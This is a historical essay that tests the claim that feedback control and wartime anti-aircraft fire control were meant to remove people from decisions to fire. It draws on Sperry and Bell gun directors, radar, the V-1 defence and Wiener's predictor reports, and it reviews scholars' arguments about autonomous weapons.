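# Feedback control and the removal of people from weapons decisions: the historical argument and its critics

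## What does the historical argument claim?

Feedback control steers a machine by measuring the gap between what it is doing and what it should be doing, then using that gap to correct its next action. Engineers used it in steam engines long before the Second World War. During the war, the bombing of cities made shooting down aircraft urgent, and laboratories began working on anti-aircraft guns. Motors and calculating devices gradually took over work that gun crews had done by eye and hand. Air-defence networks, guided missiles and armed drones later used related techniques.

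Some historians and critics conclude from this sequence that engineers designed feedback-based targeting to pre-empt human decisions for the sake of speed and accuracy, and that military planners wanted it because they saw people as slow and unreliable. If this historical argument is right, a weapon that picks its own targets does roughly what the technology was originally meant to do. Testing the argument requires defining some terms first, and in particular distinguishing clearly between aiming a weapon and deciding to use it.

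### Feedback and the machines built on it

Mindell (1996), a historian of technology, begins *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, with the standard example of feedback, the governor of a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weighted balls. If it runs too fast, the balls swing outward and a linkage closes the steam valve a little; if it runs too slowly, they drop and the valve opens. If *r* is the desired speed and *y* is the actual speed, the governor responds to the error, *e = r − y*, by adjusting the engine to bring *e* closer to zero. This is negative feedback. A clock, by contrast, follows a fixed plan without measuring whether the result is right, which engineers call open-loop control. Mindell's title comes from George Philbrick, a member of the American wartime committee on fire control, who wrote in 1945 that an alignment error serves as "datum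 for its own annihilation", meaning that the device uses the error as information to remove it.

A servomechanism is a motorised device that uses feedback to bring something, such as a gun barrel, to a commanded position. If the commanded elevation is 40 degrees, the motor drives the barrel until its measured angle matches. The servomechanism does not calculate the angle needed to hit the target. A predictor (often called a director) does that by working out where a moving target will be when the shell arrives. If an aircraft flies at 100 metres per second and the shell needs 15 seconds to reach it, the gun must aim at a point 1,500 metres ahead of the aircraft. But the flight time depends on how far that point is from the gun, so the predictor has to solve for the point and the time together, and keep doing so as the aircraft moves. The calculation also depends on an assumption about what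 the pilot will do in those 15 seconds. Fire control includes all the tracking, calculating and aiming needed to hit a target, but not the decision to attack.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worked on an anti-aircraft predictor during the war, later named the study of control and communication in animals and machines cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman. Feedback was its central idea. Wiener described machines of this kind as having effectors to act with, senses that record both the surroundings and the machine's own performance, and "central decision organs". The informatics scholar Hamid Ekbia applies this description to the modern drone in *Killing in the Name of Precision*. The word "decision" is broad here, since these organs settle whatever the machine does next, from turning a gun barrel two degrees to the left to choosing whom to hit.

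### The steps of an attack

It helps to take an attack apart.

| Step | What has to happen | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something is there | Sensing, which serves both kinds |
| Identify | Establish what it is and whose it is | Part of the engagement decision |
| Authorise | Judge that one may and should attack this target now | The engagement decision itself |
| Track | Follow the target's position over time | Control |
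| Predict | Work out where it will be | Control |
| Aim | Bring the weapon to bear | Control |
| Fire | Release the weapon | Control, though also the last chance to hold back |
| Assess or stop | Measure the miss; judge whether to go on | Control for the miss, engagement decision for going on |

The order of these steps varies, and a crew may track an aircraft for minutes before anyone knows whose it is. The last column matters most. Tracking, predicting and aiming have a measurable right answer, so an instrument can show how far off the crew or the machine was. No instrument can do this for authorising an attack, which requires a judgement about a particular target at a particular moment, on evidence that may be wrong, under rules that somebody has to interpret. Identification falls between the two. A machine can perform it as a measurement, for instance by checking whether an aircraft returns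 the correct coded signal, but the result is used directly in the decision to attack.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe which steps on this list are left to people. With a person in the loop, someone must complete the authorise step for every attack. A person on the loop has only the stop step, so the machine proceeds from detection to firing unless someone intervenes. A person out of the loop has neither step. The American Security Project, a Washington research group, gives Project Maven as an example of a system with a person in the loop. Maven is a US Defense Department programme whose software analyses drone imagery and passes possible targets to human decision-makers. Software like this, which proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, is called a decision-support system. The group's example of a system with a person on the loop is the Phalanx,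 a ship's gun that in its autonomous mode selects targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires by itself.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's 2023 definition similarly covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Bächle and Bareis, 2025, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*). A weapon with a person on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can intervene but does not have to, can therefore also count as autonomous.

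Two ambiguities cause a lot of confusion. The first is in the word "loop". For a control engineer, the loop is the circuit of measuring and correcting, and a gunner who turns a handwheel to keep a sight on an aircraft is part of it. If a servomechanism replaces the gunner's hands, a person has left the feedback loop, but an officer still gives the order to fire. An article on military robots in The Conversation says that the wartime proximity fuse, which set off a shell at a chosen distance from its target, in some cases took the human out of the loop completely. That is true in the engineer's sense, but in terms of the list above, the fuse timed the explosion after people had decided to shoot.

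The other ambiguity is how specific the authorisation has to be. A New York Times report, reproduced in the Geographical Imaginations blog post *Crossing the line*, describes a test of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile off southern California. A bomber's crew launched the missile and at first directed it. Halfway to the target, it broke off communication, then selected one of three ships and struck it. The Pentagon called the weapon semi-autonomous because people were sufficiently involved in the targeting. The physicist Mark Gubrud, an early critic of such weapons, called it "artificial intelligence outside human control". Each description has some basis, since people authorised an attack but the missile selected the ship.

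### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The historical argument runs together claims that could be true or false independently. They will go by short names from here on.

**The intent claim** is that designers meant their machines to pre-empt human decisions. Evidence for it has to come from specifications, contracts, reports and letters of the designers' own time that show which steps of an attack they set out to automate and what they expected the people around the machine to keep doing. An engineer who wanted to replace a gunner's handwheel may still have wanted to keep the gunner's commander.

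**The motive claim** is that planners wanted to remove people from weapons decisions because people are fallible. The relevant evidence is what planners wrote about human performance and whether they measured it. This evidence has to distinguish distrust of people from other reasons planners may also have had, such as the speed of attacking aircraft or the wish to keep their own crews out of danger.

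**The effect claim** is that the systems displaced human decisions, regardless of what anyone intended. Testing it requires evidence of how the systems were used, including who could approve or refuse an attack, how many seconds that person had, and what they did when the display was wrong. A design memorandum from 1942 cannot settle this, and a mistaken shootdown decades later is little evidence of what the designers intended.

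### Who argues what

An article in The Conversation gives the plainest version of the whole argument. It credits Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow with finding the feedback loop while they studied how an aircraft's actual motion departed from its predicted motion. It says Wiener's theory went beyond assisting people, because the technology could be used "to pre-empt human decisions", removing the fallible human so that decisions would be better and quicker. This passage presents intent and motive almost together, although "could be used" describes a capability rather than a plan. Whether Wiener's own project fits this account is a separate dispute, in which the historian Peter Galison's reading of Wiener has been the most influential. The article also gives a second motive, unrelated to fallibility, which is that governments suffer politically when their own soldiers die. Finally, it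 makes a claim about the effect of ATLAS, a US targeting system for combat vehicles. The Defense Department had promised that a person would always make the final decision to shoot, but the article says this person is there as "ethical cover" for an act that is already almost wholly mechanical.

Jeremy Packer and Joshua Reeves, two media scholars, emphasise motive. The subtitle of their 2013 article "Romancing the Drone" refers to "anthropophobia", or fear of the human, which they trace in military thinking from SAGE, the computerised American air-defence network of the 1950s, to swarms of drones. *Killer Apps* (Packer and Reeves, 2020) starts from communication. By "media" they mean any technology that selects, stores, processes or transmits information, which includes radar as well as newspapers. According to the publisher's summary, military strategy now demands perfect communication in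 a battlespace "increasingly inhospitable to human frailties", which makes it necessary to replace people with machines. In this account, the human being is a poor component in an information system.

In the University of Toronto Mississauga interview *Killer apps*, Packer also describes how the public case for such weapons shifted. As drones spread in the late 2000s, officials gave assurances that a human would always remain in the kill chain. By the mid-2010s, people were suggesting that machines might behave more ethically than soldiers because emotion does not sway them. Packer also argues that if American planners are convinced that China or Russia will build fully autonomous weapons, and that only a better AI system can detect and fight one, they will build their own, whatever they think of human operators. Packer regards this outcome as inevitable.

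Their chapter in Bächle and Bareis's collection makes a different argument, which belongs with the effect claim. Packer and Reeves argue that each new detection technology produces the kind of enemy it can detect. Photographs and fingerprints produced a biological enemy, the polygraph produced a psychological one, and data science produces an enemy found in the network. They attribute this latest stage to positive feedback, in which a system amplifies disturbances that a governor would damp. In their account, such a system never settles and automatically keeps finding new threats.

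The philosopher Manuel De Landa argues that distrust of human judgement is much older than feedback control. His *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991) traces a transfer of cognitive structures from humans to machines, from the siege artillery of the Renaissance through the "clockwork armies" of the Thirty Years War to computerised battle management. According to John Protevi's outline, *Manuel DeLanda*, the second chapter's thesis is that military discipline always tries to eliminate judgement, and that "predatory machines", weapons that find their own targets, are the latest stage of this effort. On this view, drill and the servomechanism both serve the wish to remove human judgement. That strengthens the claim about motive but makes feedback less distinctive, because a clockwork army, like a clock, works without it.

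Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, is harder to place. In *The Closed World* (1996), Edwards treats the computers of Cold War America as metaphors as well as machines. Planners pictured the globe as a closed system that they could watch and manage from central control rooms. Computers made this picture believable, and the picture in turn shaped what the military wanted computers to do. Edwards also traces a habit of describing both minds and machines as information processors. The argument is about what planners found natural to want, and it does not depend on any engineer having set out to remove people from weapons decisions.

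Ekbia comes closest to making only the effect claim. He links armed drones directly to cybernetics by matching their sensors, command centres and missiles to Wiener's three kinds of organ. He also argues that "kill lists" built with predictive software have lowered the threshold for counting someone as an enemy. But he explicitly denies "a linear causality" between cybernetic thinking and drone warfare. In his account, the notion of control was part of modern thought before Wiener, and cybernetics made it a scientific ideal. Drones also have other ancestors, including Britain's use of aircraft to police its colonies, which Ekbia illustrates with the six planes sent in 1920 to bomb an insurgent leader in the Horn of Africa. He considers the original intent benign because the anti-aircraft work was meant to protect people from bombing, though its descendants reversed that purpose.

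All these writers speak of decisions passing from people to machines. Jutta Weber and Lucy Suchman, who study science and technology as social practices, doubt that people and machines can be separated so neatly. They use "autonomous weapon" to mean one that automates target identification and the initiation of fire in ways that rule out deliberate human intervention, and they oppose such weapons. But in *Human–machine autonomies*, Weber and Suchman (2016) argue that automation results from practices in which people can intervene, and is not an inevitable "advancement" that the rest of us merely observe. An earlier draft, quoted by Geographical Imaginations, goes further and describes autonomy and responsibility as arising within a particular arrangement of people and equipment, so that autonomy is not a property of the machine alone. In her briefing to United Nations weapons talks, *Situational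 awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), Suchman accordingly allows that a human, a machine or a complex system of both may act autonomously.

Mindell, who built control systems for undersea robots before turning to history, remarks that automation was "never as simple as replacing a human function with a machine". A servomechanism that takes over a gunner's handwheel still needs someone to set it up, give it a target and notice when it goes wrong, and that person may be in another room and able to see less. Weber and Suchman still want law and ethics to distinguish which acts are human, because holding anyone to account for a killing depends on it.

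## What did wartime anti-aircraft control automate?

Whether designers meant to pre-empt human decisions depends on which steps of an attack they set out to mechanise. In wartime anti-aircraft guns, they mechanised mostly tracking, predicting and aiming, and the arithmetic of gunnery explains why. At 300 miles per hour, an aircraft covers about 2.7 kilometres during a 20-second shell flight. Suppose a shell does damage only if it bursts within 40 yards (37 metres) of the aircraft. If the pilot changes heading by 0.8 degrees as the gun fires, the aircraft ends up about 2,700 × tan 0.8° ≈ 38 metres to one side of the predicted point, and a shell that bursts exactly at that point does no damage.

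As aircraft flew faster and higher, gunners had to aim much farther ahead of them. In Mindell's comparison, the gunner had to aim about 750 yards ahead of a plane flying at 100 miles per hour at 5,000 feet, but 3,660 yards ahead of one flying at 250 miles per hour at 8,000 feet. Gunners also had little time. Earl Chafee, who directed fire-control engineering at the Sperry Gyroscope Company, calculated in 1930 that a 100-mph bomber would stay within effective range for at most two and a half minutes. At 250 miles per hour, that shrinks to one minute, and the shell had to arrive before the bombs fell.

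Engineers simplified the calculation by assuming that the aircraft would fly straight and level at a constant speed. This was reasonable during a bombing run, because the crew had to hold steady for up to a minute to line up the bombsight. But guns placed far enough forward to hit a bomber before it released its bombs would be firing before the run began, when the pilot could still turn.

### The people inside a Sperry director

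In 1931 the US Army ordered twelve of Sperry's T-6 directors, the first anti-aircraft director it formally procured. The T-6 was a box about four feet on a side that rotated on a pedestal. Some of its crew rode on it while the rest walked around beside it.

1. A separate crew member with a stereoscopic range finder brought two images of the aircraft together, which gave its distance and so its altitude.
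2. Two operators on the director followed the aircraft through telescopes, one for compass direction and one for elevation.
3. The machine converted these readings into a position on a flat map. Two more operators, one for north–south motion and one for east–west, adjusted handwheels until their dials matched a reference, which gave the aircraft's velocity.
4. The machine multiplied velocity by an estimated flight time for the shell and added the result to the present position.
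5. Metal cones, which Sperry called ballistic cams, held the army's firing tables in the shape of their surfaces. A pin resting on a turning cone rose and fell to give, for example, the extra elevation that gravity made necessary. The cams also gave a better estimate of the flight time, which went back into step 4 until the two agreed.
6. Another operator matched a pointer to send the gun's direction to the battery. There the gun crews turned their guns to match pointers of their own, and set each shell's time fuze by hand.

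The T-6 needed nine operators, not counting those at the range finder or the guns. Most of them watched a dial that showed an actual and a desired value, and turned a crank until the two matched. They were closing feedback loops by hand, and Sperry called them "manual servo-mechanisms". The company explained in a publication that it was often easier to rely on people "who fulfill no other function than to act as servo-motors".

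Sperry's documents partly support the claim that designers wanted to rely less on people. One specification called for "minimum dependence on 'human element'", and the company promised that operators would need little skill or judgement. It argued that a country that had to raise an army quickly could not count on trained crews. Mindell thinks the operators did more than Sperry admitted. Tracking data were noisy and contradictory inputs could jam or damage the mechanism, but even an unskilled person could smooth out a jerky reading or ignore an absurd one. However, none of these nine jobs involved deciding whether to shoot. The T-6 also had a platform for a fire control officer.

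The pointer-matching jobs were automated first. Sperry's next director, which the army adopted in 1934, needed only four operators because electric servomotors did most of the matching, and later models replaced the two people who matched velocities. Automating the guns took longer because the army doubted that powered mounts were reliable and did not press for them until it received reports from the Battle of Britain that they were "absolutely necessary". By then the largest remaining uncertainty was how long different crews took to set the fuze and load the shell. Engineers offered automatic setters and loaders, but crews refused to use them because they thought the machines endangered their fingers.

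### Radar, electrical directors and the proximity fuze

In 1940 engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed a director that represented each quantity by a voltage. Specially shaped resistors would replace the cams, and servomotors would solve the equations by driving the difference between two voltages to zero. The National Defense Research Committee, which funded civilian research for the American war effort, paid for its development, and the machine entered service as the M-9. Bell kept close to Sperry's method of prediction, including its assumption of constant altitude, to make the two machines easy to compare. The project's final report described tracking as the only manual work left.

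The army bought the M-9 because Sperry could not make enough directors, not because the M-9 performed better or because officers distrusted gun crews. It ordered 200 in November 1941, before testing any, and the prototype later did about as well as Sperry's machines on the test range, or slightly worse. Officers had already told Warren Weaver, who ran the committee's fire-control section, that they would buy the M-9 even if it was not as good. Unskilled workers could assemble it from existing components, whereas a machinist had to drill hundreds of holes, accurate to one ten-thousandth of an inch, to shape a single cam for a Sperry director.

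The SCR-584 radar, built by the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, automated the tracking of aircraft. With earlier sets, an operator watched echoes on a screen and turned a handwheel to keep a marker on the right one. The SCR-584's beam was slightly off-centre and rotated thirty times a second, so the echo from an aircraft away from the axis grew and faded with each rotation. Servomotors used this variation to swing the antenna back towards the aircraft. The set could follow a target to within a twentieth of a degree at up to 32,000 yards. Its operators sat in a dark, air-conditioned trailer instead of in the open, and they still had to select the target.

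Sperry's power drives then moved the 90-millimetre guns to the angles the director calculated, so gun crews no longer had to match pointers by hand. The company delivered more than 7,500 of the drives in 1942 and 1943.

The last addition was the proximity fuze, which used a miniature radar inside the shell. With a time fuze, someone had to set when the shell would burst before it was fired, and an error in the predicted flight time wasted the shell. A shell with a proximity fuze only had to pass close to the target. Mindell points out that until then, anti-aircraft fire had been open-loop once the shell left the barrel, because nothing could correct it in flight.

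### The flying bombs

Germany began its main V-1 attack on London on the night of 15 June 1944. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft carrying explosives. In the first 24 hours, 144 V-1s crossed the English coast and 73 reached Greater London. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the defence, described the campaign in an official despatch printed in The London Gazette (1948). In the early weeks, fighters brought down about 30 per cent of the V-1s, while guns and balloons together brought down only 8 to 10 per cent.

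In theory the V-1 was an ideal target. Hill wrote that gunners for the first time faced "targets that could not dodge". The V-1 held its course, speed and height, as the directors assumed every aircraft would, and never made the fraction-of-a-degree change that could save a piloted bomber. Mindell remarks that it matched the constant-altitude assumption precisely because no one was flying it, while bomber pilots had quickly learned not to fly straight and level. General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns, recalled in The London Gazette (1947) that raiders also came in below 100 feet because radar almost never detected them there.

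The V-1 reached about 340 miles per hour at the coast and flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. It was too high for the light guns, but so low and fast that it crossed the heavy gunners' field of view before they could work the predictor and turn the guns by hand. From late June, Pile replaced mobile heavy guns with electrically driven fixed ones, and the first SCR-584s and improved predictors arrived. In mid-July Hill moved the whole gun belt from the hills south of London to the coast. About 23,000 men and women moved with it, and the heavy guns were in action there by dawn on 17 July.

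*Flying Bomb Attacks*, a 1944 newspaper article preserved by Papers Past, reports success rates given by Duncan Sandys, who chaired the government committee on countermeasures. The guns shot down 17 per cent of the bombs that entered the belt in their first week on the coast and 74 per cent in the last week. According to Hill, the defences as a whole did better in the second week than ever before. In the third, when bad weather hampered the fighters, the guns shot down more bombs than the fighters over a full week for the first time. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached and only four reached London. The guns shot down 65, the fighters 23 and the balloons two.

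Mindell instead measures the guns' share of the entire attack and finds a similar change. The guns destroyed 343 bombs, or 10 per cent, between 18 June and 17 July, and 1,286, or 34 per cent, from then until the end of August. Even so, Time's *The Score for Robots* credited pilots with destroying 1,900 bombs over the summer and gunners with 1,500.

A comparison with piloted aircraft suggests how much the target mattered. A member of Parliament quoted in Hansard (1948) credited Britain's anti-aircraft guns with 822 enemy aircraft and 1,972 flying bombs. The difference is partly due to equipment, since the flying bombs all came in the last year of the war, when the guns were best equipped. But the guns also had to hit a V-1 to stop it, while they could disrupt an attack by piloted aircraft without hitting any. A British account of the 1940 fighting on ibiblio says that gunfire almost always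 unsettled dive-bomber pilots, so that few bombs fell accurately even when no plane came down.

### How much did each device contribute?

The National Interest's *Cruise Missile Defense 101* says that the guns fired about 2,500 shells for each V-1 they destroyed early in the campaign and about 100 by August, and credits the new radar and fuzes together. The sources are not enough to separate their effects, because too much else changed at the same time. On the coast, hills no longer cluttered the radar screens, fighters no longer got in the way, and the guns could use proximity-fuzed shells, which endangered people and property when fired over land. Engineers from the Radiation Laboratory also went from battery to battery tuning sets and training crews. However, Pile reports in The London Gazette (1947) that during the battle he had to give up fit men to the army and replace them with less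 fit ones.

The guns' new position cannot explain most of the improvement, because they moved in a few days and their success rate then climbed for weeks. Hill attributes the climb to growing experience and new equipment.

The electrical director probably contributed least as a calculator, since it had performed about as well as Sperry's machines, although Bell improved its smoothing of noisy data before production. It was easier to correct than Sperry's machines. When engineers used an SCR-584 to track shells in flight, they discovered a serious error in the army's firing tables. The error was already built into the cams of every M-7, Sperry's latest director, but Bell could still remove it from its own machine.

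The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Bell director could not shoot down aircraft reliably without the proximity fuze and was "good enough" with it. That may be slightly too strong. Mindell credits the SCR-584 radar, the M-9 director and power drives with shooting down aircraft over the Anzio beachhead in Italy in March 1944, and his account does not include the proximity fuze. The radar and director brought the shell close to the target's path, and the fuze made up for errors in timing. Each device was therefore more useful in combination with the others, and it may be a mistake to assign each a separate percentage of the credit.

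### Who gave permission to fire

People identified the targets. On 13 June, an observer in Kent noticed an aircraft that made "a swishing sound" and glowed at the rear, and shouted "Diver", the code word for a pilotless aircraft. Hill set the rules for when the guns could fire. Under those he issued in June, the guns did not fire in very good weather, so that fighters could hunt freely. In bad weather, the fighters stayed away and the guns could fire freely. In middling weather, a fighter could follow a bomb into the gun belt, and gunners had to hold their fire when one did. Outside the belt, only light guns linked to the communications network could fire, and only at targets their gunners could see when no fighters were about.

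These rules worked badly. A fighter travelling at six miles a minute could enter the field of fire unnoticed, and pilots complained that their own side was shooting at them. Hill therefore banned fighters from the belt entirely from 17 July. Pile had asked for freedom of action in a strip extending from 10,000 yards out to sea to 5,000 yards inland. Gunners there no longer had to check whether a fighter was chasing each bomb.

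The guns' most successful weeks thus followed a change in the rules as well as in the machinery. The new rules moved a judgement from the gun crews to Air Marshal Hill, who made it in advance for a whole stretch of coast. They also depended on keeping friendly aircraft out. When the Germans began launching V-1s from aircraft over the North Sea that autumn, British bombers needed to cross part of the new gun line, and Hill again restricted the guns.

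On the Continent, too, officers decided whether the guns could fire. *Operations of the Air Defense Division, Supreme Headquarters, Allied Expeditionary Force, 1944-45*, a monograph by Brucker, an American colonel on the headquarters staff, describes rules that let air force controllers temporarily restrict gunfire when nobody could identify an approaching aircraft. Guns in the most vital areas were exempt. In the American army sectors, a liaison officer alerted the guns or held them back, depending on how the aircraft was identified. The army and the air force argued at length about who should command these guns, but neither proposed leaving the matter to a gun director.

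### Rearranged or abolished?

Mindell concludes that Sperry, Bell Laboratories, MIT, and the US Navy with its contractors had each developed ways of using feedback long before anyone spoke of cybernetics, and that the war brought them together. The operators of the T-6 were closing feedback loops in 1930, so gunnery did not need Wiener to introduce the idea, and his predictor never saw combat. Haigh (2003), reviewing the book that grew out of Mindell's thesis, notes that earlier historians had seen Wiener's wartime work as a sharp break with the past, and that Wiener's own history of feedback left the engineers out. Haigh accepts the correction but thinks Mindell leaves open a question it raises, namely why historians should care about cybernetics if engineers managed without it.

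Mindell also argues that automation rearranged human work more than it eliminated it. Comparing the T-6 with a well-equipped coastal battery gives this claim mixed support.

| Task | Sperry T-6, about 1930 | SCR-584 and M-9, 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Select the target | People | People |
| Follow it | Two operators with telescopes | Radar, with people as a fallback |
| Measure its distance | Range-finder operator | Radar, with people as a fallback |
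| Calculate where to aim | Cams, with operators matching pointers | Electrical circuits and servomotors |
| Point the gun | Gun crew matching pointers | Power drives |
| Set the fuze | Gun crew | Nobody, with a proximity fuze |
| Permit fire | Officers | Officers |

Several jobs in the middle of the table disappeared, including matching pointers and setting fuzes. But the force still needed many people. According to Skylighters, 22,000 anti-aircraft troops from three nations defended Antwerp against V-1s for 154 days. Radar also created new work. Bell engineers who toured the batteries in the summer of 1944 found that operators had to keep choosing between radar, telescopes and range finder. They also had to track by hand when a target flew low, when several flew close together, or when the enemy might be jamming the set.

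Ivan Getting, who had led work on the SCR-584, wanted to automate much more. In April 1945 he wrote to a navy admiral that human judgement introduced wrong guesses, that operators succumbed to "battle fever", and that the mind was slow compared with modern servomechanisms and could not use all the available data. This is close to the motive that the historical argument describes. He was asking the navy to give priority to a new system, the Mark 56, and the people he wanted to replace were those who tracked targets and did calculations. Mindell thinks that much of their difficulty arose because separate organisations had designed the radar and the director, rather than because of human limits. The navy was not fully persuaded either. Its chief, Admiral Ernest King, backed the Mark 56 but insisted that it include optical tracking as well as radar, and the design kept two sailors in the director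 who could find and follow a target by eye.

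## Was Wiener's predictor meant to replace human judgement?

The Conversation's version of the historical argument relies largely on the example of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, whose anti-aircraft predictor never aimed a gun in combat. The evidence of what they intended is unusually good. Wiener sent Warren Weaver a final report on 1 December 1942 and a long supplementary letter on 15 January 1943. The National Defense Research Committee circulated both as one confidential document, which has since been declassified.

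Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, set out to improve on the assumption, built into gun directors, that an aircraft would fly straight. The committee's fire-control division explained in a preface that it wanted a better method because enemy pilots would stop flying straight if gunners ever became deadly against aircraft that did. Even pilots who tried to fly straight never quite managed it, and the crews tracking the aircraft added errors of their own.

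### Predicting from averages

The simplest forecast takes the aircraft's position now and its position ten seconds ago, draws a line through them and extends it. Engineers called the earlier position the memory point. If *X* is the position along one direction, the average speed over those ten seconds is (*X* now − *X* ten seconds ago) / 10. For a shell that takes 20 seconds to arrive:

future position = *X* now + 20 × (*X* now − *X* ten seconds ago) / 10
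= 3 × *X* now − 2 × *X* ten seconds ago

An aircraft that was at 1,000 yards and is now at 2,000 should be at 6,000 − 2,000 = 4,000 yards when the shell arrives.

The weakness of this rule is that it triples any error in the present position. If the trackers misread that position by 15 yards, the prediction is wrong by 45 yards, and Wiener counted a burst as a hit only if it came within 40. Moving the memory point back to 20 seconds reduces the factor to two, but the predictor then keeps using the old direction for longer after a turn.

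Wiener had met the same conflict in a more extreme form in his first designs. He tested them on MIT's differential analyser, a mechanical computer, using paths made of straight segments joined at angles. The designs that predicted best along the straight segments swung far past the path at every corner. Adding stages to the circuit made the prediction more accurate but the overshoot exponentially worse. In his memoir *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), Wiener compared this to Heisenberg's principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its speed. He concluded that no predictor could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly stable, and that the task was to find the best compromise.

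To find the best predictor, Wiener needed a single number for how bad a predictor was. Hits mattered most, but they are whole numbers, and the mathematics of minimising works poorly on them. He instead used the mean square error, the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the whole flight. He knew that this measure had "serious faults". A shell that bursts a mile away is as useless as one that bursts 100 yards away, yet its squared error is about 310 times larger. A method could therefore have the lowest mean square error because it made its widest misses smaller, even if it scored no more hits.

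The compromise also depends on how aircraft actually move. Wiener measured this with autocorrelations. Take the distance an aircraft moves in each second, multiply each value by the value *k* seconds later, and average the products; call the result *C(k)*. A large *C(k)* means that movement tends to persist for *k* seconds. Suppose the predictor has to forecast the next second's movement as *w* times the last second's. The mean square error is then

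*C(0)* − 2*w* × *C(1)* + *w*² × *C(0)*,

which is smallest when *w* = *C(1)* / *C(0)*. If movements one second apart are strongly related, *w* is close to one and the predictor relies on the recent past. If they are unrelated, *w* is zero and the past is no help.

Wiener's calculation for the guns worked in the same way, with ten weights instead of one. His prediction was the present position plus a weighted sum of the aircraft's last ten one-second movements, using the weights that minimised the mean square error 20 seconds ahead. The memory-point rule gave all ten movements a weight of two, so the methods differed only in how they weighted the same ten seconds of data.

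All this works only if the averages are stable, so that one flight resembles another. Wiener called that "a question of fact".

### Imitating a pilot with a spot of light

Before they had records of real flights, Wiener and Bigelow made artificial ones. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator turned a control to make another spot follow it. Bigelow made the control awkward by having it set the second spot's speed instead of its position, and by adding weights and springs that made it feel wrong in the hand. The operator faced a task that was, in Wiener's words, "strictly beyond his capacity for accurate performance". He kept lagging, overshooting and correcting, and because the task stayed too hard, his errors stayed statistically consistent. The resulting curve looked something like an aircraft's track.

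The apparatus turned the gap between the two spots into a voltage. One pen recorder drew this voltage directly, and another drew the output of a prediction circuit that Wiener and Bigelow had adjusted using the autocorrelations of earlier runs. Because people handled the control differently, the two men set the circuit for a particular person at a particular stage of training. Wiener recalled that the second recorder could then draw the shape of the curve about half a second before the operator produced it.

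According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Wiener was trying and failing to model a fighter pilot's evasive manoeuvres with these lights. The December report describes a success, with "a very significant degree of prediction". But the prediction reached only half a second ahead, when a heavy shell needed 20 seconds, and the test used an operator chasing a light, not a pilot flying an aircraft. In the summer of 1942, Weaver's section told the two men to find out how real aircraft flew before anyone built a predictor. They toured army, navy and university sites, and the Antiaircraft Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina, gave them records of two flights, 303 and 304.

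### Runs 303 and 304

For each second of a run, Wiener predicted the aircraft's position and compared it with the record. In December, he calculated the statistical weights from run 303 and applied them unchanged to run 304, because a method had to work on flights other than the one used to design it.

On run 303, the statistical prediction was closer than the memory-point rule 67 per cent of the time and greatly reduced the worst errors, but it produced only two more hits. On run 304, it had a slightly smaller mean square error but five fewer hits. Wiener had foreseen that his measure, mean square error, could improve without an increase in hits.

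The January letter reports another comparison, with a different statistical method. Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories had proposed a predictor that drew its line from a memory point fixed at the start of the run. Wiener tested that predictor, a version with the memory point always ten seconds back, and a version that used Wiener's statistics to correct the sideways errors of Bode's method.

| Report | Method | Hits, run 303 | Hits, run 304 |
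|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | Statistical, with weights from run 303 | 43 | 48 |
| December 1942 | Memory point ten seconds back | 41 | 53 |
| January 1943 | Bode, with a fixed memory point | 6 | 35 |
| January 1943 | Bode, with a memory point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| January 1943 | Bode, with a statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

The ten-second rule scored 41 hits on run 303 in December and 22 in January, so Wiener evidently changed something in the procedure. Only results from the same month can safely be compared. In both months, the statistical method gained one or two hits on run 303 and lost five or six on run 304. The fixed memory point did badly on run 303 because that course was visibly curved. Wiener added that he could easily find statistical methods that scored more hits on either run, but not on both.

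In December Wiener wrote that "no great consistent improvement in long range A.A. fire is to be expected" and that existing equipment was already much closer to the best possible than he had thought. He mainly blamed the shell's 20-second flight, during which the aircraft had a considerable chance of changing its pattern, "whether voluntary or involuntary". Unless further tests came out much better, which he doubted, he recommended that work on long-range predictors focus on faster production and simpler use in the field. In January he said that a proper design would need records of dozens and probably hundreds of flights, and that any great improvement was too far off to matter in the war.

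Freeman Dyson gives a different explanation in The New York Review of Books. He writes that the army could not wait for Wiener and Bigelow's hardware and chose a less sophisticated Bell system that would be ready sooner. The army was certainly in a hurry, but Wiener's own figures showed no advantage in waiting, since a rule simple enough to write on one line did as well as his theory.

The theory did have other uses. The mathematics that separates an aircraft's true path from tracking errors also separates a faint radar echo from electrical noise. Wiener set out the theory in a restricted monograph that engineers called the "yellow peril" for its yellow cover. He recalled that designers of gun controls used it freely during the war.

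### The evidence on intent

Neither document proposes that a machine should decide whether to fire. This omission is only moderately informative, because Weaver had asked about prediction and had no reason to ask about anything else. Still, Wiener's design dealt only with a calculation that gun directors already performed.

People appear in the reports mainly as a source of error. When Wiener separated the motion in run 303 into slow and fast variations, he found a gap between them at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He attributed the slower variations to the aircraft and the faster ones to the people tracking it, and based his weights on the slower ones. People still did the tracking in this scheme, and the calculation removed some of their errors.

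One sentence in the January letter is much closer to the historical argument. Bode's apparatus allowed the memory point to change in the middle of a run, and Wiener thought that letting an operator control it gave the operator "too much" freedom of judgement. Wiener did distrust human judgement here, and he offered no measurements to support this, since none of the methods in his table had an operator moving the point. But the operator was judging how much of the aircraft's past to use in drawing a line, and an officer who never touched that setting could still refuse permission to fire.

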